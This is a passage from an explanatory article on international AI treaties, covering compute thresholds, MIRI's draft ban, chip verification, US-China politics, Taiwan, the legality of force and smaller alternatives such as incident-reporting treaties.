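- Time to reach 10^24 operations: about 5 years

A secret group of 16 chips could therefore cross the lower threshold in under three weeks but would need years to reach the banned level. Anyone trying to break the ban sooner would need hundreds or thousands of chips, which are harder to buy and hide. A few companies make the most advanced chips and the machines that produce them, so inspectors could also track new chips from the factory.

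Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, argued in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that training computation is a poor guide to risk because the relationship between them keeps changing. That year, Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for three years, the same performance would need about 23 times less computation, and a training run just under a compute threshold could perform as well as one that would now be far above it.

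MIRI's draft agreement would ban research that makes training more efficient or the agreement harder to verify. The ban follows from the draft's limit on training, but it is the hardest part to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but they would have to rely on interviews, intelligence and whistleblowers to learn what a few dozen researchers were thinking about. Governments would also have to justify the ban under the right to freedom of research.

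Checks on AI chips are not yet ready to verify compliance with an international agreement. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Mauricio Baker and colleagues, 2025) identifies six largely independent ways to check compliance, including security features inside chips, monitoring devices attached to them and programmes for whistleblowers. It suggests that states could eventually combine these into a reliable system. But engineers have yet to build or properly test some of the technology, and rival governments would want to see it resist serious attempts at cheating before trusting it.

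Another common objection is that treaties take too long. Governments began serious negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1980, and it took effect in 1997. At that pace, an AI treaty could arrive long after the systems it was meant to prevent. A draft prepared in advance could shorten the wait, as one did after Chernobyl. MIRI's team admits that the political will for its agreement does not yet exist, and that advances in AI could make the draft less effective.

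The most serious problem is getting states to consent. In September 2025 an American official told the UN Security Council that the United States rejected centralised international control of AI. China has proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI, but mainly to share the technology and coordinate rules, not to stop its development. Chris McGuire, a former American official quoted by VOA, says the United States has an advantage but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This makes a freeze hard to negotiate, because the United States would have to give up its advantage and China would have to accept staying behind. McGuire thinks the September summit may already have achieved nearly as much as the relationship between the two countries allows.

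Two governments could control a large share of the world's most advanced AI work, so a treaty would not need 190 members to have an effect. But it would need the main chip suppliers, and Taiwan, which makes most of the world's most advanced chips, would be legally difficult to include. Few governments recognise it as a state, and China would object to its signing as one.

States that stayed out of the ban would not be bound by it. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept that governments might have to destroy a data centre that was violating the ban. The UN Charter allows force only in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authority, and on any ordinary reading, training an AI system is not an armed attack. The Council could authorise force if it decided that the project threatened international peace, but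 its permanent members could veto action against themselves or their close allies.

Other proposals would require less of states at the start. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), by Rebecca Scholefield and colleagues, suggests a conditional treaty. Developers could go on training systems above a computing threshold, but national AI safety institutes would audit them and could order a pause if they found the risk unacceptable. As with a tail risk treaty, which this resembles, governments would have strong reasons to dispute a finding of unacceptable risk. The auditors would also need a test for when a system is becoming dangerous, and researchers do not agree on one. In 2024, Duncan Cass-Beggs and colleagues proposed a framework convention on AI. It would bring in more governments but would limit nothing until they agreed on protocols.

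A treaty on reporting incidents would be a smaller step than any of these. It could define a serious incident and require each government to make its companies report one within days. The government would then have to tell any affected country. The United States and China accepted similar duties for nuclear accidents in the 1980s, and this treaty would not require either to slow down its AI companies. Like a treaty on laboratory leaks, it would have to protect employees who reported accidents. It would not stop anyone from building a dangerous system, but in a case like the Medicare intrusion, the affected government would hear about it within days of the company discovering it.
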